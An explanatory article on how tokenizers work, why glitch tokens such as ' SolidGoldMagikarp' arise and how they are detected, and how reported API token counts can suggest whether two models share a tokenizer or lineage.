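# What shared tokenizers and glitch tokens reveal about how language models are related

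## What does a tokenizer do, and what can two models share?

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each piece a number. A large language model computes with those numbers rather than with letters. Developers build the tokenizer separately, before they train the model, and some adopt one that another developer has published. Two models from different companies can therefore share a tokenizer even if they have little else in common.

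This makes closed models harder to study. Outsiders can query a closed model but cannot inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They normally reach it through an API, an interface that takes in text, returns text and often reports how many tokens it counted. Suppose an outsider asks two closed models to repeat the same odd string, and both return something else. Strings with this effect are usually called glitch tokens, and the best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp". They are entries in the tokenizer's list that make a model behave abnormally, usually because the training text contained them rarely or never.

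If two models share a failure, they may use the same tokenizer, their developers may have trained them on similar text, or one developer may have started from the other's finished weights. The explanation matters for safety testing. If one model descends from the other, a safety test of one gives some reason to expect a similar result from the other, but a shared tokenizer alone may not.

### How text becomes numbers

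A tokenizer's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, and each token's number in that list is its token ID. Any vocabulary of whole words leaves out some names, compounds and new words, while a vocabulary of single characters leaves nothing out but splits every text into a very long sequence of tokens. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual method today, is a compromise between the two. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a 1994 compression algorithm so that translation systems could handle words that were not in their training data.

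BPE starts from single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. The developer decides when to stop. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary and removes none, so the vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for open models, gives an example in its course page *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*. The toy corpus has five words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. These words use seven letters, which can take the IDs 0 to 6 in alphabetical order: b, g, h, n, p, s, u. Four merges then add four more entries to the vocabulary.

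| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Token ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | 7 |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | 8 |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | 9 |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun | 10 |

The tokenizer merges "u" and "g" first because the pair occurs 20 times, with 10 in "hug", 5 in "pug" and 5 in "hugs". After that, "ug" counts as one symbol, so it can be part of the third merge.

The tokenizer splits a new text into characters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s" (token IDs 9 and 5). The word "bug" never occurred in the corpus, but the tokenizer can still encode it as "b" and "ug" (0 and 7). The frequent word "pun" has its own vocabulary entry, so it becomes a single token.

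A different corpus would produce a different list. If "bun" had occurred 30 times instead of 4, the four merges would have been "un", "bun", "ug" and "hug", in that order. "Bun" would then be one token instead of two, "pun" would be two instead of one, and "hug" would have the ID 10 instead of 9. A vocabulary is thus a rough record of what was frequent in the text it was built from, and the number of tokens a string takes reflects that record.

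Many working tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters, so they can represent any string, including scripts and emoji missing from the corpus. Working tokenizers also usually split the text into word-like chunks before merging, and no merge crosses a chunk boundary. Developers add special tokens by hand, regardless of frequency, to mark things like the beginning of a text or the end of a message. The resulting vocabulary is much larger than eleven entries. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a tokenizer with 201,088.

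### From token ID to vector and back

A token ID is a label, so arithmetic on it would be meaningless; token 10 is not greater than token 9 in any useful sense. The model therefore first looks up each ID in a table called the embedding layer, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For "hugs", the model fetches rows 9 and 5, and from then on those rows are its only access to the word's spelling.

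Most current models are transformers, which follow broadly the same steps after tokenization. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes these as a token embedding, a series of blocks, and a token unembedding. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second layer, which processes each position separately. Both layers add their results to a running vector for each position.

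The unembedding, or output embedding, turns the last of these vectors back into scores for tokens. It too has one row per vocabulary entry. Write *h* for the final vector and *e*ⱼ for the output row of token *j*. The score of the token, its logit, is the product of the two vectors:

*z*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ · *h*

A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

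The serving software then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The engineering blog Made of Bugs describes this loop in code. With the toy vocabulary, the model would produce eleven scores at every step. If the text so far ended in "hug" and token 5 had the highest probability, the most likely next token would be "s".

Some models use one table for both input and output, while others use two. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of under-trained tokens (vocabulary entries that a model encountered rarely or never in training), treats the two designs separately because training has different effects in each on tokens that are absent from the text.

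Before training, the tables and the blocks hold random numbers, called the initialization, which training changes step by step. If two developers use the same tokenizer but start from different random numbers, both models will look up row 9 for "hug", but the contents of the two rows may be unrelated. This is because the tokenizer determines which row a model looks up, but not the numbers that training puts there.

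Models that share weights usually also share some or all of their vocabulary, though models can share a vocabulary without sharing weights. A developer who continues training somebody else's model will normally keep its tokenizer, because the rows of the embedding table make sense only under the old numbering. Câmara, the founder of a company that develops language models, writes in *Inherited Weights* (2026) that changing the tokenizer means re-learning the input layer. Adding entries at the end of the list is easier, and some developers do so. For example, Rakuten 7B, one of the models that Land and Bartolo examined, is a derived model with extra tokens for Japanese.

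### Seven things that two models can have in common

People often call two models "related" without saying how. Models can share at least seven components, most of them independently of the others.

1. The tokenizer file contains the vocabulary with its IDs, the merge rules, the rules for dividing text into chunks, and the special tokens. Two files can also overlap without being identical. The gpt-oss tokenizer, according to OpenAI, extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini with tokens for a new chat format.

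2. The corpus behind the tokenizer is the text in which somebody counted the pairs. It is often smaller than the text on which the model trains. Anyone who adopts a published tokenizer adopts the traces of this corpus too, perhaps without ever having had the corpus itself.

3. The pretraining corpus is the much larger body of text from which the model learns to predict the next token. It may coincide with the tokenizer's corpus, as it does for GPT-NeoX, an open model whose developers used a dataset named The Pile for both. Nothing forces a developer to do this.

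4. The architecture is the plan of the network: how many blocks, how wide the vectors, what sort of attention. A published description is enough to copy it, and the copy contains none of the original's trained numbers.

5. The initialization or the weights. Two training runs can start from the same random numbers, which is possible within one laboratory and unlikely between two. Far more often, two developers start from the same finished weights. The pretrained model that they take as their starting point is the base model.

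6. The post-training data consists of the examples with which developers turn a base model, which merely continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Unrelated base models can go through post-training on the same examples, or on answers written by the same third model.

7. The serving stack is everything that the operator of a service puts around the weights: hidden instructions, sampling settings, filters on what goes in and comes out, and the chat template.

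A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that a service adds around a user's message before passing it to the model. API users never see it. The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, and the template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B, both of which come from the base model Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses the user's messages in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role marker before each speaker's turn. Someone judging by the templates alone would wrongly conclude that the models are unrelated. They could also make the opposite mistake, because an operator can give two unrelated models the same template.

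Câmara points out that much of the protection users notice in a large assistant sits outside the model, so the same base model can behave differently at another endpoint (the address at which a service answers requests). If an odd string disappears, a filter may have removed it before it reached the model.

### Lineage

Of these components, the weights determine lineage. Two models share a lineage if developers trained one from the other's weights, or if both descend from a common ancestor. Research on tracing models uses much the same definition. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) counts a pair as related if the underlying models are identical or linked through derivation, regardless of the settings used to serve them. It counts every other pair as unrelated, even if the models have similar architecture, training or performance. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025)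 contrasts models derived from a base model, by post-training or by storing its weights at lower precision, with models trained independently from scratch.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, is hard to classify. If the student starts from its own random weights, it receives no weights from the teacher, so the two have no lineage under the strict definition, however much the student learns from the teacher's answers. Their similarities are then classified under training data.

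A positive tokenizer test is primarily evidence about the tokenizer file. Conclusions about the pretraining corpus and about lineage each need their own additional evidence.

### Computing in the same way

For safety work, whether two models work alike now often matters more than their lineage. Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model's internals may study a proxy model instead, hoping to predict how the closed one behaves. How well this can work depends partly on mechanistic similarity, the degree to which two models use the same internal computations to produce their answers, not just how similar those answers are.

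The last clause of that definition matters because different procedures can give the same answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives an example in which the procedures are known. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. A model can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or it can count to check for duplicates, since ten numbers without a duplicate must be a full set. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 small transformers for each. All 600 are at least 96% accurate, so it would be hard to tell from the answers alone whether a model sorts or counts.

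Measuring the similarity is hard even with the weights in hand. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, argue that the field still lacks a rigorous metric, and go through the candidates:

- Comparing outputs depends on the inputs that the researcher happens to choose. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, will not show up unless the trigger is among them.
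- Comparing activations, the vectors inside the network, has the same weakness, and the result also changes with the way a network spreads a computation over its layers.
- Comparing raw weights goes wrong because networks have symmetries. Reorder the neurons in a layer, adjust the connections to match, and the network computes exactly what it did before with a different-looking table of numbers.

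Their own metric avoids these problems, but only for networks of a modified design. They doubt that any practical metric could avoid them for the networks in ordinary use.

Under a looser definition, from *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), two models are mechanistically similar if their predictions stay the same under the same set of changes to the input. If changing the background alters one image classifier's answer but not another's, the two rely on different attributes. This kind of test is useful, and an outsider can run it with queries alone. It identifies which features of the input matter but not what the model does with them, so the sorters and the counters could both pass.

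To study the mechanism more closely, a researcher needs access to the model's internals. The test that Sun and Toneva propose requires comparing hidden representations and altering parts of each network, and a typical API permits neither. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and examine the outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some of the activations. White-box access provides all activations and gradients and allows fine-tuning. Most current third-party evaluations have black-box access, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and members of the public seldom have more. Nearly anyone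 who claims that a closed model computes something in the same way as an open one is therefore inferring it from behaviour and from whatever the developer has disclosed.

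## Why do glitch tokens exist?

In February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins, researchers at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, published a list of strings that OpenAI's models could not repeat. They discovered the strings by accident while developing a way to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. As part of this work, they sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters of neighbouring vectors. GPT-J comes from different developers but uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the two models share 50,257 tokens.

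The clusters mostly grouped related words together. To see what a cluster was about, the researchers looked up the token nearest its centroid, the average of its vectors. Whatever other tokens a cluster contained, the same few odd strings kept turning up near the centroid, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

Web searches explained little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, gave stranger answers, which varied with the token and the wording of the request. They included apologies for not hearing, spelled-out unrelated words, other glitch tokens and insults. The researchers estimated that about 15% of its answers contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" unrelated to the request.

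The answers also varied between runs at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer every time. The researchers guessed that several tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the software picked.

They then screened the whole vocabulary and found 374 problem tokens, of which they called 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". One of the merely confused tokens is "Ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". On 14 February 2023 they noticed that ChatGPT now handled the strings normally, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. The older GPT-3 models still produced strange answers.

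### Where the strings came from

The researchers and their readers traced most of the strings within weeks. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the username of a Reddit user who belonged to r/counting, a forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. The forum's most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks", " RandomRedditorWithNo" and " davidjl" also come from the forum's ranking of its members.

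Another group, including "wcsstore", "catentry" and "quickShipAvailable", matches field names in the source code of an online shop's pages. Others match text in log and data files from video games such as Minecraft, Rocket League and Kerbal Space Program. Nobody found a source for "?????-?????-", one of the strings that GPT-3 responded to with insults.

These identifications rely on matching strings, because outsiders do not have the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. StarCoder2, an open model for programming, can be checked directly because its developers published their tokenizer's training text. Land and Bartolo searched that text for some of the model's oddest tokens. Several long runs of Latin filler text came from a single document that repeated the text to illustrate Java variable names. Some Swiss German words came from the solution list of one Wordle game. BPE counts pairs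 regardless of where they occur, so one repetitive file can be enough to create a vocabulary entry.

### How a token goes untrained

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from less filtered web text than it later used for training. Comments that contain only a number are obvious candidates for removal from a training corpus. Removing them doesn't change the vocabulary, which is already fixed, so the usernames of the people who posted them keep their tokens and embedding rows.

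How training changes such a row depends on which table it is in. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's prediction error. A row of the input table can affect a prediction only if its token is in the text the model is reading. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" never occurs in the training text, its input row keeps its random initial values.

Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step to stop them from growing too large. For the row of an absent token, decay is then the only change. Write *a*(*t*) for the input row after *t* steps, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the decay:

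*a*(*t*) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ *a*(0)

With η at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, 100,000 steps would shrink the row to about 5% of its original length. The model therefore receives either leftover noise or something close to zero, neither of which contains any information about the string.

The output table works differently, because every row in it affects the result at every step. If token *j* is not the correct next token, a simple training step changes its output row *e*ⱼ as follows, with *p*ⱼ and *h* again standing for the token's probability and the final vector:

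*e*ⱼ ← *e*ⱼ − η *p*ⱼ *h*

This moves the row away from *h* and lowers the token's score. The update moves a token's row towards *h* only when that token is the correct one, which sometimes happens for ordinary tokens but never for absent ones. All absent tokens therefore receive much the same updates, and Land and Bartolo argue that this makes their output rows point in a similar direction. The model can then give all of them very low scores at once.

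Repeating the string is therefore difficult because the input row does not identify it and the output row makes it very unlikely to appear.

In models that use one table for both input and output (tied embeddings), training updates to a token's output vector also change its input vector. The vector of a token that never appears in the training data therefore moves away from its random starting values, but these updates come only from contexts where the token was not the correct next token. GPT-2 has tied embeddings and GPT-J has untied ones.

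An example in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that the fault lies in the token, not the spelling. The researchers asked text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered appropriately. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

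Being in the vocabulary does not by itself make a token a glitch token. Land and Bartolo's test confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. Both GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text.

### Fragments left over from merges

A token can also go unused when the tokenizer and the model learn from exactly the same text. The toy vocabulary from the previous section shows how. Its tokenizer encodes the five words of its own corpus as follows:

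| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| hug | hug |
| pug | p + ug |
| pun | pun |
| bun | b + un |
| hugs | hug + s |

The letters g, h, n and u each have an entry, but none of them appears as a separate token any more. These four of the eleven entries would get no training as inputs, even though all four letters are in the corpus.

In a real vocabulary, single letters also appear elsewhere, but longer fragments may not. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because BPE created it as a step towards " TheNitromeFan". Common words can leave fragments too. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When "Infrastructure" occurs in a text, the tokenizer keeps merging until it reaches the whole word, so the model receives the token for the word and not the one for the fragment.

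Rumbelow and Watkins noticed a related effect in ChatGPT. When a long glitch token contained a shorter one, the output sometimes broke off where the shorter one began.

Land and Bartolo describe several other kinds of entry that get little or no training:

- Single bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses the eleven highest byte values. A tokenizer that starts from all 256 bytes has an entry for each of them anyway.
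- Partial characters. Many characters outside the Latin alphabet take two to four bytes, and merges can leave behind entries that contain only some of them.
- Special tokens. Developers often reserve unused entries so that they can add functions later without changing the tokenizer.
- Unreachable tokens. No text produces these entries, usually because of a configuration error or a conflict with tokens that somebody added by hand. The Command R models from the company Cohere have more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens.

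Unreachable tokens waste space but cannot cause a glitch in ordinary use, because the tokenizer never passes them to the model. A fragment can cause a glitch if a user types it on its own.

### Near the centre or far from it

The first glitch tokens were discovered because they lay near the middle of the embedding space. Rumbelow and Watkins measured each token's distance from the centroid of the whole vocabulary to check whether this was generally true. The glitch tokens were among the closest in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but tended to be among the farthest in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

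The models also differed in how well they could repeat the tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins began their prompt with three examples of repetition, since these models weren't trained to follow instructions. They tested 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Position of anomalous tokens | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
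|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | near the centroid | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | far from the centroid | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | near the centroid | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

All three models repeated most of the nonsense strings, so unfamiliar spelling does not explain their failures on the anomalous tokens. GPT-2 XL repeated about half of the anomalous tokens, while GPT-J, a much bigger model, repeated only a fifth.

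Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat, or that the models might have been initialized in different ways. Three models are too few to test either idea. Tied embeddings do not explain the pattern, since GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both have them but show opposite results. Distance from the centroid therefore cannot serve as a general test for glitch tokens.

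### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo instead based their test on what training should do to an absent token. For models with untied embeddings, they use the length of the input row *a*ⱼ:

*L*ⱼ = ‖*a*ⱼ‖

If weight decay has shrunk the rows of absent tokens, those tokens will have the smallest values.

Tied embeddings need another measure, because the pushes on the output side change the row. Land and Bartolo start with a set *R* of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders or the eleven impossible bytes. They average the output rows of these tokens to get a reference vector *u*, then measure the angle between *u* and every other row:

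*u* = (1/|*R*|) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ, with *i* running over *R*

*C*ⱼ = 1 − (*e*ⱼ · *u*) / (‖*e*ⱼ‖ ‖*u*‖)

The second quantity, *C*ⱼ, is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A token with a small *C*ⱼ points in nearly the same direction as the known unused tokens and has probably had a similar history. The measure does not depend on where in the space those tokens lie, so it avoids the difficulty with GPT-2 XL.

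Both measures rank the vocabulary, but neither provides a natural cut-off. Land and Bartolo therefore test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model. They leave out partial characters and unreachable tokens because they cannot automatically write a suitable prompt for them. They put each remaining token into three prompts, all designed so that a normal token would be very likely to come next. The first describes a device that repeats its input and gives a long series of examples. The second is a question about what the string means, preceded by an example in which the answer begins by quoting the string. The third repeats the token many times.

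The model generates three tokens for each prompt. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability that the candidate token reaches at any of these positions in any prompt, and they count the token as under-trained if that probability is below 1%. This test is strict, because a token that the model usually gets wrong still counts as normal if its probability reaches 2% even once.

To find out how many tokens the 2% shortlist misses, they used OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI for which they had counts of how often each token occurred in the training data. Developers rarely make such counts public. The indicators followed the counts closely across ten orders of magnitude, from tokens that never occurred to the most frequent ones.

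They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of these, so testing 2% of the tokens found about 92% of the cases. The choice of indicator made little difference here, as four alternatives based on the output rows led to between 177 and 179 confirmed tokens.

One check on one model cannot show that the method works equally well on others, and the input measure depends on how the developer applies weight decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo would have needed the output measure for it. In GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models, decay applies only to rows that the model uses in a given step, so the rows of absent tokens are short but not close to zero. Land and Bartolo found that the ranking still worked for these models. These differences fit the explanation of how tokens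 go untrained, because rows shrink towards zero only when decay applies to them.

Across the models they examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary typically failed the test.

### Searching by the model's uncertainty

Later work tries to do without assumptions about the shape of the embeddings. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token *t* and look at its probabilities for the next token at the point where the repetition should appear. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

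*H*(*t*) = −Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *t*) log *p*(*v* | *t*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and highest if all tokens are equally likely. In every model that Wu and colleagues tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones. This fits the earlier guess that GPT-3's unstable answers came from near-ties.

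Computing the entropy for the whole vocabulary would mean running the model once per token. GlitchMiner saves most of these runs by estimating. It starts from one token, *t*₀, and uses the gradient, which describes how the entropy changes as the input vector moves:

*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*₀) + ∇*H*(*t*₀) · (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₀)

The estimate is reliable only at short distances, so the program applies it to the 32 nearest tokens it has not yet checked. It runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and repeats the process. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

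Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten open models by counting how many of each method's first 2,000 candidates were glitch tokens. GlitchMiner averaged 980, and Land and Bartolo's method averaged 886. Li and colleagues' GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of glitch tokens in the embedding space, averaged 93.

GlitchMiner's overall lead over Land and Bartolo's method is modest and varies widely between models. For Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens and the older method found 186. The older method found slightly more for Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,893 against 1,839, and also did better among the first 1,000 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B.

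GlitchMiner gives weaker evidence of why a token fails than Land and Bartolo's indicators do. A short row in the input embedding matrix is fairly direct evidence that a token was absent from training, whereas high entropy shows only that the model's prediction is uncertain. Some of the additional tokens GlitchMiner finds may be hard to repeat for other reasons. Outsiders cannot run either method on a closed model, because GlitchMiner needs gradients and Land and Bartolo's indicators need the weights.

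### Types of glitch token

Li and colleagues asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. The models used three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total. The researchers collected 7,895 glitch tokens and sorted them into five types by appearance. The percentages below are shares of each model's glitch tokens.

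| Type | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 26% | 6% | 27% |
| Only punctuation and symbols | `]!=` | 36% | 48% | 5% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 17% | 35% | 2% |
| Characters outside basic English text | réalis | 13% | 8% | 46% |

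The types describe the strings but don't explain how they became glitch tokens. "ByPrimaryKey" could be a leftover fragment or a name from a file that was missing from the training corpus, and we can't tell which from its spelling.

The researchers also sorted the wrong answers into spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated completions, repetitions of the question, and random characters. Random characters were the most common symptom in the repetition task for all seven models. The refusals show a weakness of the definition. In one, GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, probably because of its safety training, which gives no reason to think the token was rare.

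The character count is doubtful evidence for a similar reason. A model receives a vector instead of a token's letters, so it may handle the token well without knowing its length. Tang and colleagues used the same three tasks on ten open models and disagree that the failures reflect a general weakness in counting. At least 80% of the tokens in each vocabulary pass all the tasks, which suggests that the failures are specific to particular tokens.

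The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues found that 22,026 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B fail at least one task, and 11,733 fail the repetition task. For Llama3 8B, an earlier version with a vocabulary of the same size, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens from their shortlist. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but the tests differ far more. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy in response to a single request, so even a small slip counts as a failure. Land and Bartolo show the model many examples first and count a failure only if the probability of the right token stays below 1% throughout.

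## Can token counts show that two models use the same tokenizer?

Outsiders can study a closed model's tokenizer without access to the weights. Many APIs report how many tokens each prompt contained, because customers pay by the token. A tokenizer splits the same text the same way every time, so the count depends on its vocabulary and merge rules.

Tokenizers can produce very different token counts for the same string. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) ran several published tokenizers on "123456789012345". The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 splits it into 15 tokens, that of Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4 into 9, and those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 into 5 each.

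The reported count also includes text the user did not write, such as the chat template and any hidden instructions. In *Forty Questions*, a study of how to identify the model behind an API, Parikh (2026) sent the question "What is today's date?" to a range of models. The reported count was 12 input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 for xAI's Grok 4.7. Most of that gap must be hidden text, because two tokenizers could not differ nearly that much on a four-word question. Raw counts therefore can't show whether two models share a tokenizer until the hidden text is excluded.

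### Subtracting the hidden text

Write *T*(*x*) for the number of tokens that a tokenizer produces from a text *x*. Let *u* be the user's text and *s* the hidden text that the service puts in front of it. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, describes the reported count as a sum:

*c*(*u*) = *T*(*s*) + *T*(*u*)

Many templates also add a few tokens after the user's message. These tokens are the same for every message, so the first term can include them.

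Now take two endpoints that use the same tokenizer but have different hidden texts, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The token-count differential, which is the difference between their counts for the same text, is

*c*₁(*u*) − *c*₂(*u*) = [*T*(*s*₁) + *T*(*u*)] − [*T*(*s*₂) + *T*(*u*)] = *T*(*s*₁) − *T*(*s*₂)

The outsider's text cancels out, so whatever they send, the differential should equal the difference in token count between the two hidden texts, which the outsider doesn't need to see.

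In this invented example, endpoints A and B use the same tokenizer and have hidden texts of 10 and 30 tokens, respectively. Endpoint C uses another tokenizer and has a hidden text of 25 tokens.

| Text | A | B | B − A | C | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 16 | 36 | 20 | 31 | 15 |
| Another short question | 19 | 39 | 20 | 34 | 15 |
| Long paragraph | 150 | 170 | 20 | 156 | 6 |

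The paragraph shows that A and C use different tokenizers, since it takes 140 tokens in A's and 131 in C's, and the differential drops from 15 to 6. The two short questions don't reveal the difference because they take 6 and 9 tokens in both.

The first text in such a comparison only establishes the difference between the two endpoints' token counts. It isn't evidence of a shared tokenizer, because any two endpoints will show some difference on it. Each later text tests whether that difference stays the same, so three texts provide two tests.

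If a developer has published the tokenizer, one endpoint is enough. davedean sends a short baseline text such as "Hello", then a longer text, and subtracts the first count from the second. This again cancels the hidden text, and the difference can be compared with the result of running the published tokenizer locally.

### Conditions for a constant difference

The sum holds only if the tokenizer always cuts a text in the same way, as ordinary BPE does, and no merge crosses the boundary between the hidden text and the user's text. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, if the hidden text ends in "h" and the user's text is "ug", the "h" and "ug" take two tokens separately but merge into one, "hug", when the texts are joined. Templates usually prevent this by placing a fixed marker at the boundary.

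The hidden text must also have the same length in every request. Parikh found a case in which its length depended on the form of the request. One provider's endpoint for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 counted 19 more tokens than other providers' endpoints did. When Parikh added a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, the surplus fell to 1, probably because the added prompt replaced a default one.

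Finally, the endpoint must report its count faithfully. The count can leave out text of a fixed length if it does so every time, since including that text would only change the constant. In Parikh's tests, GPT-5.5 and four other models gave the current date even though the reported count was only 11 or 12 tokens, roughly the length of the question in its template, which suggests that the date came from uncounted text.

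*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the token counts reported by 75 endpoints for open models on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many providers, with counts computed from each model's official tokenizer and chat template. The counts disagreed for 44% of the endpoints. Some of these deviations don't stop the method from working. For instance, an endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B always reported 25 tokens too many, which looks like a fixed hidden prompt. An endpoint for Llama Guard 4 is more troublesome because its count for the same message changed from call to call.

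### When different tokenizers agree

If all the conditions hold and the differential varies, the two tokenizers must be different, but a constant differential does not prove that they are the same. The toy vocabulary changed when "bun" became more frequent in its corpus, but "hug", "hugs" and "bug" take the same number of tokens in both versions. Testing only these three words would therefore give a constant differential between two different tokenizers. A text with one "pun" and one "bun" would not reveal the difference either, because in each version one of the words takes one token and the other takes two.

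Token counts also don't show how a tokenizer numbers its tokens. The token "hug" has a different ID in each version but counts as one token in both. Counts on ordinary text don't distinguish a vocabulary from an extended copy of it either, such as the gpt-oss version of GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Real tokenizers often agree on the token counts of short texts. A blog post by davedean compares the counts of Pony Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in February 2026, with those of four published tokenizers on 17 short strings. On six of the strings, including "Hello, world!" and "indivisibility", all four tokenizers gave the same count as Pony Alpha. GLM-4's tokenizer matched on 16 of the 17, Qwen2.5's on 11, and those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on 10 each. An unrelated tokenizer can therefore match on 10 of the 17 strings.

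GLM-4's token count differed from Pony Alpha's on only one string, a series of three emoji, which came to 9 tokens for GLM-4 and 7 for Pony Alpha. davedean guessed that Pony Alpha was a new GLM model with a slightly updated tokenizer. Xi's list of anonymous releases identifies Pony Alpha as GLM-5.

Grok 4.7's billed token count exceeded GPT-4o's by exactly 1,235 on every message that Parikh sent. The formula alone would suggest that xAI and OpenAI use the same tokenizer for these models, but the match may be a coincidence, because the messages were all brief questions and requests. Parikh also treats the GPT-4o count only as a rough reference.

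### The case of Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, free and without a named developer. Users sent it about 300 prompts designed to reveal its identity, and none got a credible answer. Xi measured its token counts on 23 August, while the developer was still anonymous.

Ox Alpha's token counts were exactly 75 higher than those of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on every text Xi could compare from a set of 20. Three models from other developers also seemed to match, but only on short prompts.

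| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Differential on three short prompts | Differential on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

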